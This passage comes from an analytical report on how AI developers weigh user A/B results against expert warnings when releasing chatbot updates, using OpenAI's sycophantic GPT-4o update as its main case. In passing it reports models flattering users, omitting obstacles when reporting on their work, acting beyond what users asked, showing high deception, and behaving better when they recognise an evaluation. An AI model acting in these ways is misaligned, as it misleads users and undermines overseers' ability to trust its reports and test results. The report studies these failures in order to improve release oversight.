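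The charge that expert warnings are paternalistic is partly fair. Experts can be mistaken about what people want, and a clinician who regularly sees chatbots' worst effects may underestimate their ordinary benefits. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) offers some support to GPT-4o's defenders. Expert raters compared answers to 50 requests for advice posted on Reddit and rated GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on almost every quality except sycophancy. They also preferred both models' answers to the human ones.

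This doesn't contradict the clinicians who preferred GPT-5, because they were judging difficult conversations that OpenAI had chosen, on topics such as psychosis and suicide. GPT-4o may have been slightly better at everyday advice and worse in a crisis. Neither study can show which model OpenAI should have offered to everyone, since that depends on how to weigh a small benefit to many people against serious harm to a few.

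Disagreements between experts and users don't always fit the charge of paternalism, because experts sometimes want a kinder chatbot. In *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), six experts reviewed health advice that a language model had based on users' diaries. They agreed moderately well about whether the advice was correct but disagreed about its tone. They were more critical than users, and about a quarter of their 79 remarks raised concerns about tone and language, including complaints that the advice was condescending, too direct or unsympathetic.

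A chatbot can protect people without becoming less pleasant. In 2026 OpenAI tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. An A/B test based on preferences would therefore have given the company no reason either to add them or to leave them out.

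One reply to the charge of paternalism is that users' clicks may not show what they would want after thinking it over. Someone can enjoy a flattering answer and still wish the chatbot had been frank, as in the model of an impulsive and a reflective self. An expert who objects to the flattery may be defending the user's own wishes. Some Claude users who immediately regretted sending messages it had drafted would probably have welcomed such an objection.

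But experts can't assume that they know what users would want on reflection, or they could dismiss any preference they disliked. They have to ask users, preferably after those users have seen the results of the advice. This reply is also weak against GPT-4o's most committed defenders. They may have misjudged the model's effects on them, but they had used it for months, compared it with its successors and given reasons for preferring it.

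Experts have the most authority on questions of fact. A psychiatrist can judge better than most users whether an answer is likely to strengthen a delusion, and a programmer can check whether code is secure. Experts have less authority on questions that are partly about values, such as how much warmth an adult should get from a chatbot or how much risk is worth taking for companionship. Clinicians can inform these decisions by predicting the consequences, but their training doesn't give them a special right to decide what another person should care about.

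Judging a release by its average effect is also a value judgement. Recht objects that people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average. A version that slightly improves millions of conversations and badly harms a few people can have an excellent average effect, and statistical skill cannot show that this is acceptable.

Many warnings mix the two kinds of question. "This model flatters people too much" combines a claim about how often the model flatters with a judgement about how much flattery is acceptable. Testers can establish how often it flatters by comparing versions. In HH's case, OpenAI had already judged what was acceptable when it published a rule against sycophancy in the Model Spec, so a tester who cited that rule would have been applying the company's own standard rather than personal taste.

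## Rules for combining ratings and warnings

In April 2025 OpenAI had no rule for what to do when users preferred a new version but expert testers had doubts about it. A developer can choose a rule before anyone becomes attached to a particular candidate. It can combine the signals into a single score, set minimum standards for every release, give experts a veto, or pause and investigate whenever they object. These rules are easier to compare once we work out how much an objection should count when the A/B test results are good.

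### An objection and a good A/B result

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 10% of candidates have a hidden fault, in this case flattery, and experts object to 60% of the faulty candidates and 15% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, they object to 60 of the 100 faulty ones and 135 of the 900 sound ones, or 195 in total. An objection therefore raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 60/195, or about 31%.

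Suppose also that users favour 80% of the faulty versions, because people like flattery, but only 50% of the sound ones. Among the versions that experts objected to, users will favour 48 faulty ones and 67.5 sound ones. A good A/B result therefore raises the chance of a fault further, to 48/115.5, or 42%.

Let p be the chance of a fault, G the gain from releasing a sound version, and L the loss from releasing a faulty one, both compared with keeping the current version. Then

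expected value of release = (1 − p)G − pL.

The expected value of releasing the version is negative when L/G is greater than (1 − p)/p. With p at 0.416, the developer should withhold the version if the loss from a faulty release is more than about 1.4 times the gain from a sound one. If the experts had not objected, p would be 0.08 with the same A/B result, and the loss would have to be more than about 12 times the gain to justify withholding the version.

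The A/B result has the opposite effect if users dislike the fault. Suppose the experts suspect that a coding assistant forgets its instructions, and users favour only 20% of versions with that fault. A good A/B result then lowers the chance of a fault from 31% to 15%, and the developer should release the version unless the loss is more than 5.6 times the gain. An objection that names the suspected fault is much more useful than a vague one, because the developer can't interpret the test without knowing whether users would like the fault.

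The calculation assumes that experts are as likely to object to a faulty version that users favour as to one they don't, and that the same is true of sound versions. This may be wrong, since experts might object to a lively but harmless new tone that users enjoy. If users favoured 80% of the sound versions that experts objected to, a good A/B result would leave the chance of a fault at 31%. Testers who have seen a good A/B result may also keep their doubts to themselves, so a developer should record their opinions before they see it.

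### Adding the signals together

A weighted score converts the signals into numbers and adds them up, so a large gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another. Specialists in A/B testing call this an overall evaluation criterion. Bing's criterion weighs revenue against measures of user experience, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on such tests.

HH would almost certainly have passed under a weighted score. Suppose OpenAI had rated each signal from −2 to 2, with 2 for the A/B test, 1 each for the offline and safety evaluations, and −1 for the testers' feeling that the model was slightly off. If the three favourable signals shared the remaining weight equally, the testers' opinion would have needed more than 57% of the total weight to stop the release, and few companies would give that much to a vague doubt.

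A team can easily game such a score by improving whichever component is easiest to raise, or by arguing for different weights after seeing the results. A score that gave enough weight to heart reactions would have ranked Meta's most aggressive version highest, despite its needless farewells. Han and colleagues suggest avoiding this in training by optimising for hearts only when an answer already scores highly for helpfulness.

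On the other hand, a mistaken objection takes only a few points off a candidate's score, so a good candidate can still pass. The greater practical difficulty is settling on a score. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, note that this usually takes long research and strong agreement within a company, and that staff may struggle to interpret a complicated score.

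### Setting minimum standards

Schultzberg and colleagues at Spotify describe a different rule. The company recommends releasing a change only if at least one success metric improves and no guardrail metric worsens by more than an agreed margin. For example, a change meant to increase the time people spend on music must not do so at the expense of podcasts. Spotify also checks for other deterioration, such as more crashes, and for signs that the experiment went wrong.

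A guardrail metric passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. This is stricter than merely finding no significant loss, which could happen because the test was too small. Suppose the old version points out the main flaw in 75% of bad business plans, the new version is exactly as good, and the permitted loss is 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of passing, the developer must test each version on about

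(1.64 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 231 plans.

With the value 1.64, a version that is exactly 10 points worse has at most a 5% chance of passing. Forty plans per version were enough to reveal a large fault in the earlier example, but the developer needs nearly six times as many to rule out a moderate one.

Guardrail metrics would not have stopped HH, because none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. If one had, the result would have depended on the margin. Setting the margin before testing a candidate at least makes it harder to relax the standard for a version that everyone wants to release.

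A developer can get round guardrails by setting generous margins or by training on material that closely resembles the test. Losses can also build up unintentionally. If the rule allows each version to score two points lower than the one before, ten updates could lower the score by 20 points. Comparing every candidate with a fixed standard prevents this.

A false alarm from a guardrail metric delays a sound version while the developer collects more data or makes unnecessary changes. The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of metrics. If a sound version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore recommend making each test more powerful. If each of the five tests wrongly fails a sound version only 4% of the time, the chance that any of them does so is at most 20%.

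### Giving experts a veto

An expert veto lets a designated person or team stop a release regardless of the other signals. A veto by the Model Behavior team would have kept HH from the public. But testers who felt that something was slightly off might have hesitated to overrule everyone else, especially if a veto meant discarding months of work.

A mistaken veto loses the entire benefit of a sound update. In the invented example, experts object to about 116 of the versions that users favour, and 68 of these are sound. A veto would therefore be wrong in 58% of these cases, although it could still be worthwhile if the faulty versions did enough harm.

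Managers may also press the experts to change their minds. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). They feared the rubber seals in the rockets' joints would respond too slowly in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard that NASA official George Hardy was "appalled" by the recommendation but said he would not launch against the engineers' advice.

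The contractor therefore had something close to a veto. Its managers and engineers left the call for about half an hour, and a senior manager told Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to put on his "management hat". The managers then approved the launch, although two engineers still objected. Challenger broke apart shortly after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

A veto is harder to undermine if its holder doesn't report to the person responsible for the launch date. But an independent holder who loses nothing from a delay may object too readily.

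### Holding a release to investigate

A hold also stops a release, but only while staff look for the cause of the warning. Kohavi's *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* describes an automatic version at Bing. A few hours into a test of a new layout for advertisement titles, suspiciously high revenue triggered an alert. These alerts usually indicate a serious bug, such as charging advertisers twice. This time, revenue really had risen by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. A veto would have blocked this improvement, whereas the false alarm led only to some extra checking.

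A hold on HH would have given OpenAI time to compare HH's answers with GG's on the same weak ideas. Users noticed the flattery within a weekend, so people looking for it would probably have found it at least as quickly.

The table continues the invented example. Users favour 530 of the 1,000 candidates, and the developer considers only those for release. An investigation detects 90% of the faults and clears 90% of the sound versions.

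| Rule | Faulty versions released | Sound versions released |
|---|---|---|
| Release whatever users favour | 80 | 450 |
| Let experts veto | 32 | 383 |
| Investigate when experts object | 37 | 443 |

Investigating prevents almost as many faulty releases as a veto and loses far fewer sound ones. It also takes time. At GPT-4o's pace, each update was current for roughly ten weeks, so a week's delay would lose about a tenth of its benefit. With that cost included, the expected value of investigating is

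0.9(1 − p)G − 0.1pL − 0.1G.

If p is 0.416 and L is between about 0.4 and 10 times G, investigating is better than either releasing the version immediately or abandoning it. A developer therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of the possible harm to justify an investigation.

The 90% detection rate is optimistic if the warning is vague, because staff may test for the wrong fault. They may also design an easy test or let the hold expire at a deadline whether or not they have found anything. To prevent this, the person who objected should help design the test, and the company should decide beforehand which results would allow the release. Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to investigate later warnings less carefully.

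### Choosing the main metric

All four rules depend on what the developer counts as a good A/B result. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a paper with the same title as the later textbook, describes a bug in a Bing experiment that gave people very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's top long-term goals were its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so by these measures the bug looked like a great success.

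People were searching again because they hadn't found what they wanted, and were clicking on advertisements because the ads had become more relevant than the search results.

To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues divided the monthly number of distinct queries into three parts:

queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session).

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show which version is better. Queries per session should ideally fall, because people want to find things quickly, but they may also fall because people give up. Sessions per user should rise, since satisfied people come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's main metric.

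In a hypothetical example, each user has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. A worse version reduces sessions to nine but raises queries per session to 2.5. Total queries rise 12.5% to 22.5, which looks like an improvement, but the 10% fall in sessions per user correctly indicates that the version is worse.

Message counts have the same weakness as query counts, because a model that needs three attempts to fix a program receives more messages than one that fixes it on the first. Counting return visits avoids this weakness, but it would not have exposed what was wrong with HH, because users came back to that model more often.

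Kohavi and colleagues warn against any main metric that is easy to improve by doing something clearly wrong. Thumbs-up ratings fail that test because flattery raises them, and return visits probably fail it too for personal conversations. A chatbot developer could keep return visits as one of several metrics, but it would also need a measure that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether the user's code ran or whether the answer pointed out a planted mistake.

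### Waiting for slower evidence

Some effects appear only after months. According to specialists from several large online platforms, launch tests typically run for one or two weeks (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*). Platforms also keep holdout groups, randomly chosen users who don't receive new features, and compare them with everyone else after six to twelve months. Facebook uses its holdout group to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes (Collis, *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*).

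Long and short tests can give opposite results. Facebook weakened its quality filters for a random group of users, with the biggest effect on clickbait and on pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube made sensational, tabloid-style videos less prominent, the time people spent watching fell by 0.5% in three weeks. Within three months it had recovered and risen above that of users who did not get the change.

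Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe a method Google's search advertising team developed to measure how a product changes its users' habits. The team gave two groups different versions for about three months, then gave both the same version. Any difference that remained between the groups had to come from the versions they had used earlier. To get results sooner, the team also gave the new version to a different random set of people each day and compared them with people who had used it for weeks. The team found that people who saw poor advertisements learned to ignore advertisements in general. Partly as a result, Google cut the number of advertisements shown on phones by about half over two years.

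A chatbot developer could use the same method to find out whether flattery makes people more dependent on the chatbot or less willing to hear criticism. But it would be hard to justify giving people a version for three months that the developer suspects is harmful. Keeping a small group on the old version after a release is easier to defend, because everyone who gets the new version would have received it anyway. However, the small group may have to wait for real improvements.

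Neither method produces results in time for an ordinary release decision. A six-month holdout would span two or three updates at GPT-4o's pace, so it couldn't show which update had caused a problem. But it could reveal a gradual drift towards flattery that comparisons between successive versions miss. *Focus on the Long-Term* explains that Google also used its long studies to predict lasting effects from short-term metrics. Each study supplied only one data point, so even Google had very little data for this, and a chatbot developer with a few updates a year would have less.

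Delayed surveys are quicker. A developer could ask a random sample of users, a week or two after they sought advice, whether they followed it and how it turned out. Random sampling avoids relying on the few people who click thumbs-up, although not everyone will reply. Wording matters a lot. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that people answering on a five-point scale tend to choose four or five, and that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can get quite different answers.

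Broad questions about happiness or satisfaction rarely help with release decisions. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a major change to its news feed and found no difference in well-being from a six-month holdout group. Its staff concluded that general opinion measures were often too noisy for everyday decisions. Narrower questions worked better, such as whether teenagers had received unwanted messages from strangers. For a chatbot, "Do you regret sending that message?" is therefore probably more informative than "Are you satisfied with your life?" Even that question would miss people who still believe something false the chatbot told them.

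### Who has to prove what

If the evidence is still unclear at the deadline, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. NASA normally required its contractors to show that the shuttle was ready to fly. But Lund testified that when the engineers opposed Challenger's launch, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't do so, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that proof was impossible because five of the seals did not fail.

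OpenAI put its testers in a similar position when it asked whether their subjective doubts were enough to hold back HH. The stakes were lower than at NASA, and that should affect how much proof a developer requires. By the earlier formula, it should release a version only if

p < G / (G + L).

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the chance of a fault must be below 50% to justify release. If the loss is nine times the gain, the chance must be below 10%. In the invented example, the chance is 10% before any testing, so when the loss is more than nine times the gain, the developer needs positive evidence of safety even if nobody has objected.

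*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes this standard for severe risks from advanced AI. It compares the standard with the rules for nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect core damage in a reactor less than once in 10,000 years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers not deploy future systems until a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, has passed internal review.

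The same standard is difficult to apply to a chatbot's personality, because a developer can test for known faults but can't prove that there are no others. The version already in use may also be harmful. GG was sycophantic. A rule that delayed GPT-5 until OpenAI had proved it safe would have kept people on GPT-4o, which clinicians judged worse.

A workable compromise is to require evidence about known faults before every release. If an expert raises a specific concern, those who want to release the version would also have to answer it. A concern can be specific without including a number. When Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, was asked to quantify the danger to Challenger, he said he couldn't, but he had photographs of soot that had leaked past the seals on an earlier cold launch. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a few conversations in which the new version praises a terrible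 plan and the old one doesn't.

### Releasing a version that can be withdrawn

Developers can withdraw a chatbot update, unlike a shuttle launch, so they could give a doubtful version to a few users, watch what happens, and restore the old one if something goes wrong. Bing runs a small experiment before exposing about 10% of its users to a change. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), engineers rely on staged releases and quick rollbacks because offline tests can't fully predict how a model will behave in use.

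How much this reduces the expected loss depends on whether the developer notices the fault. Let d be the chance that it does, and s the share of the harm that occurs before the rollback. Then

expected loss from a faulty release = L(1 − d + ds).

HH was in general use for about four of the roughly 70 days that such an update might last, so s was perhaps 5%, if harm builds up evenly. If the developer notices 90% of faults, the expected loss falls to 0.145L. In the earlier example, the developer should withhold the version only if L is more than 9.7 times G, rather than 1.4 times. If the developer notices only half of faults, the threshold rises to only 2.7 times G.

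For a fault that users like, d may be low. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) points out that automatic rollback requires a meaningful measure of quality, which developers often don't have. If OpenAI had released HH to 10% of users and watched ratings and return visits, the figures would probably have looked as good as they did in the A/B test. Public complaints revealed the problem, and a smaller release would have produced fewer of them. Staged release is therefore a good safeguard only if the developer checks for the suspected fault at each stage, for example by having experts read a random sample of conversations from users who consent.

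Engineers who restore an old model may also need to restore the data and software that worked with it. ChatGPT's memory makes this harder, because if a flattering version saves a note that someone has a revolutionary theory, a later version may read that note and treat the theory as established.

Rolling back an update can't unsend a message, repair a friendship that someone ended on a chatbot's advice, or bring back a person who has died. When an update risks permanent harm like this, being able to withdraw it is a weak argument for releasing it, even to a few people.

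Models also become harder to withdraw over time. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because it posted toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that invented facts, after three days. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling dangerous models after release, notes that neither had been available long enough for many people to depend on it. The proposal warns that companies may become less willing to withdraw models as more customers build products on them.

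Users' dependence on GPT-4o was partly emotional. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save the model and found signs of personal attachment in 402, or 27%. Other users protested because they had spent a long time adapting their work to the model. People who post in a campaign are more committed than most users, but they are the ones a company hears from. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

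OpenAI withdrew HH after a few days with little resistance, but GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 15 months when OpenAI tried to replace it. A developer that counts on being able to withdraw a flattering model later may find that the people most affected by the flattery are the least willing to give the model up.

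## What developers have changed in their release procedures

On 2 May 2025, four days after it began withdrawing HH, OpenAI published a list of changes to its release procedure. It said it would explicitly approve the behaviour of each new model before launch, and would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like ...".

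Under that promise, the testers' doubts could have stopped HH, but not necessarily. OpenAI gave the testers no veto, did not name the person who approves a model's behaviour, and did not say how serious a doubt must be to block a launch. Testers who found a model slightly off could still be overruled, though no longer on the grounds that personality problems don't block launches.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. In some cases it would run an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch and give feedback. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

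Most of the evidence on whether OpenAI has kept these promises comes from its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI chooses what to include in them, so they are better evidence of what it measures than of how it decides whether to release a model.

### Announcements and alpha tests

OpenAI has largely kept its promise to announce updates, which is the easiest of its promises to check. It had not proactively announced HH, but in August 2026 it explained a change in the style of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it offered to paying subscribers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026), the company wanted more focused answers, a level of detail suited to the question and less unnecessary formatting. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards for several small updates, including one for a revision of GPT-6 Luna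 on 29 October 2026.

OpenAI has also disclosed some unflattering results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter commentary, quotes OpenAI's overview of two models released that November. The new models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user might therefore not learn that a coding assistant had been unable to run a test. OpenAI had promised to explain this kind of limitation.

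Announcements make complaints more useful, because users can connect a change in the answers to a change in the model. But the announcements come after the company has decided to release the update.

OpenAI's use of alpha testing is harder to trace. It promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so it could skip one for any given update without breaking that promise. There appears to be no public record of what alpha testers have said about a later change in personality, or of OpenAI changing a launch because of their reports. The volunteers are probably enthusiasts, who may differ from ordinary users as much as OpenAI's own staff do.

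### From sycophancy to emotional reliance

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy. Over the following year, the company's published tests focused on the related problems of emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it) and poor responses to mental-health crises.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the set of test conversations that the company created for each problem that autumn. Another language model grades the answers and checks whether they break OpenAI's policies. With these tests, emotional reliance became part of the company's baseline safety testing.

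With GPT-5.1, in November 2025, OpenAI added measurements from live use to its offline tests. The *5.1 system card* explains that the offline tests use conversations close to a worst case. These are typically very long, and an earlier model has already behaved badly in them, so the new model has to recover from a poor start. Live measurements show how common a problem is in ordinary use and can detect changes in how people behave with the new model.

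A live measure of emotional reliance could show directly whether people who return more often to a new version are also becoming more dependent on it. The return visits measured in HH's A/B test could not show this.

GPT-5.2 apparently improved again. Mashable's *OpenAI says new model GPT-5.2 is safer for mental health* (2025) reported that it scored higher than GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

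By September 2026 OpenAI was using simulated users who try to provoke bad answers. These users respond to what the model writes, so they can show how different answers change a conversation, which a fixed transcript can't. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three topics tested.

The score in these tests is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, which can be high even if many conversations contain a failure. Suppose 98% of messages comply and each conversation contains 20 of them. If failures are independent, the share of conversations with at least one is

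1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

An average score doesn't show whether failures are scattered across many conversations or clustered in a few. If they cluster, the same score could mean that 2% of conversations go wrong from start to finish, which affects far fewer people than scattered failures but may be much worse for each of them.

OpenAI has also tried to test its models as people use them. For the August 2026 update, it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for the vast majority of use (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*). At the same time, it introduced separate tests for users under 18. The GPT-6 Astra card lists emotional reliance among these tests. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for their real relationships. With users of any age, the model should not encourage relationships that are exclusive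 or foster dependency.

None of these tests can replace a test of sycophancy. A model can praise a terrible business plan without making the user emotionally dependent, and the user may be in good mental health. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on mental health, hallucination, deception and obedience to restrictions, but none devoted to sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it before each release, but outsiders would struggle to tell from the cards whether its models have become more or less flattering since GPT-5, even though flattery led to the reforms.

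### What the published scores can support

OpenAI measured how much the October 2025 update to GPT-5 improved mental-health conversations using three methods, which show how much a result can depend on the test. The compliance figures in the first row of the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, and the figures in the other rows come from OpenAI.

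| Measure | Result | Reduction in unsatisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of difficult conversations | Compliance rose from 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Estimate from recent ChatGPT traffic | Non-compliant answers became less common | 65% |
| Clinicians' grading of difficult conversations | Fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o | 39% |

The three measures used different conversations, and the clinicians compared the update with an older model, so the results needn't agree. But the automated test, which showed the largest improvement, also relied on the same written guides as the training. A model can learn to satisfy such a guide more fully than it satisfies a clinician, so a decision-maker who saw only the automated score would probably expect too much from the update.

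OpenAI does correct at least one test for a pleasing but sometimes useless quality. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians, so the company adjusts the score for length:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) / 500,

where length is the average number of characters in an answer. GPT-6 Astra had a raw score of 68.2 with an average of 3,185 characters, so its adjusted score was 64.7. This removes some of the incentive to pad answers. A similar correction for flattery would be harder to make, since a computer can count characters but has to judge whether praise is deserved.

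OpenAI also makes good use of user feedback in a test for factual errors. It collects conversations in which users reported that an earlier model had made a factual error, gives the new model the same prompts, and records whether it makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Unlike a thumbs-up reward, which favours responses that please people, this test rewards the model for fixing a specific fault. It can't cover mistakes that users believed, which are the ones a flattering model is most likely to confirm.

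Offline tests may also be becoming less useful. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves with users. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from one version to the next may therefore hide a decline.

### Limits on feedback and engagement

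OpenAI's May 2025 commitments cover how it evaluates and releases models. None limits the weight of user feedback in training, although the company thought a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to HH's sycophancy.

The company later said it had limited the influence of feedback in training, but outsiders can't assess this reform without knowing the weights or seeing the effects of changing them. The reform also coincided with Altman's "code red" memo, but Schechner and colleagues interpreted that memo as an instruction to rely more on data such as one-click ratings rather than professionals' evaluations.

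OpenAI's stated policy on engagement leaves similar room for interpretation. It puts users' goals ahead of time spent but also treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. In late 2025, the company set a growth target for daily users. These aims conflict if people return because ChatGPT flatters them rather than because it helps them, and the policy does not specify what should happen then.

Some product decisions also conflict. ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break after long periods of use, but in August 2026 OpenAI removed the limit on text conversations for free users. This lets them continue a chat without waiting, which is convenient for someone halfway through an essay, but it also removes an interruption from very long conversations, in which earlier models had been worse at noticing signs of harm.

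OpenAI has promised to consider personality problems before a launch, but it can still decide in each case that the gain in use outweighs them. A stricter policy would make emotional reliance a guardrail metric, so that an increase in daily use would count in a new version's favour only if reliance had not risen by more than an agreed margin. OpenAI already measures both, so the main obstacle would be agreeing on the margin.

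### Who can stop a release

Under OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments recommends safeguards for the most severe risks. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The company followed this procedure for GPT-6 Astra, and its leadership determined after the group's recommendation that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

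Executives make the final decision in this arrangement, so experts can formally raise concerns but can't veto a release. A board committee might, however, make executives more reluctant to dismiss a serious warning.

The framework also covers only certain dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a model's capability in one of these areas is rated "High", OpenAI cannot release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. HH would easily have met this standard, because a model does not need dangerous capabilities to flatter people.

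OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers catastrophic risks as California law defines them and systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. Its risk areas include harmful manipulation, which is closer to sycophancy. But a model that overpraises people's poems would not obviously pose a systemic risk, even if a great many people used it.

OpenAI introduced stricter reviews after a security incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the reviews that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

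Before employees can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitoring systems can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs further tests and examines any alerts from employees' use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. Internal use gives staff more time to notice a strange personality than a short vibe check would. However, the alerts are for unsafe actions, so excessive praise is unlikely to trigger one.

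In autumn 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It also invited four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

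These reforms make it harder to release a model that might escape human control or help an attacker. They offer much less protection against a model that is pleasant and obedient but bad for some of its users. To guard against that kind of model, outsiders still have to rely mainly on the May 2025 promise, which doesn't specify a decision-maker or a threshold.

### One model withheld, two released

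OpenAI has withheld at least one finished model because of its behaviour. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

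This is much stronger evidence than a promise, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market. It had said in 2025 that problems including deception would be grounds for blocking a release. Jackson (2026) credits the company for this in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but objects that it seems to have made the decision alone.

The case differs from HH's in two ways. GPT-6.1 Astra scored poorly on alignment tests, so the people who wanted to stop it had measurements to support them. The accounts of the decision also don't mention any A/B test, and there is no sign that users had tried the model and liked it. OpenAI showed that it would act on bad test results, but it is unknown whether it would act on a tester's unease when all the measurements looked good.

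OpenAI does not appear to have publicly described blocking an update because of its personality despite good user ratings. Such cases may exist, since a company has little reason to publicise an update it abandons.

In December 2025, OpenAI executives released GPT-5.2 although some employees wanted more time to improve it. There were no reports of objections to its safety or personality, so the decision didn't necessarily break the company's May commitments. But it shows that executives could still put a launch date ahead of what staff wanted, seven months after OpenAI had promised to listen to them more.

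The second case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, about seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model would refuse. It released the model with the other known fault, the tendency to leave out obstacles when reporting on its work.

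Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra may have been reasonable, since it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But both that model and the withheld one had faults related to honesty, and OpenAI has not given a numerical threshold that explains why one was acceptable and the other wasn't. "Blocking" seems to mean that such a fault can stop a release if the company judges it serious enough. An expert tester can't tell in advance how much evidence it would take to stop a release.

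### Other developers' rules

Frontier safety policies at other companies also focus on dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share, including commitments to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before adequate safeguards are ready. The policies also describe when the company will test its models and how people inside and outside the company will oversee compliance. A change that makes a chatbot more flattering but not more capable would not trigger such a halt.

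Outside these policies, Anthropic and Meta have published more specific information about ordinary chatbot behaviour. Anthropic has published rates of sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance, but these rates describe models already in use and are not a limit that new versions must stay below. Anthropic also promised that more employees would use the public version of Claude Code, which should help staff notice faults but does not set such a limit either.

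Meta's social chatbot team uses a 65% limit on predicted win rates as a warning sign, but it judges success mainly by whether people use the chatbots more often and for longer. A version that increased engagement through moderate flattery could stay below the limit, pass the safety checks and count as an improvement.

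## Proposals for outside oversight of release decisions

Developers set their own release rules and can relax them whenever they like. State officials, legislators and people who say a chatbot harmed them have tried to limit that freedom. Some proposals would change who decides on a release or what the company must test first. Others would let outsiders check the decision, protect staff who object to it, or make a bad release more expensive. The April 2025 update, HH, is a useful test of these proposals because it passed every check that could formally have stopped it.

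### Separating safety from revenue

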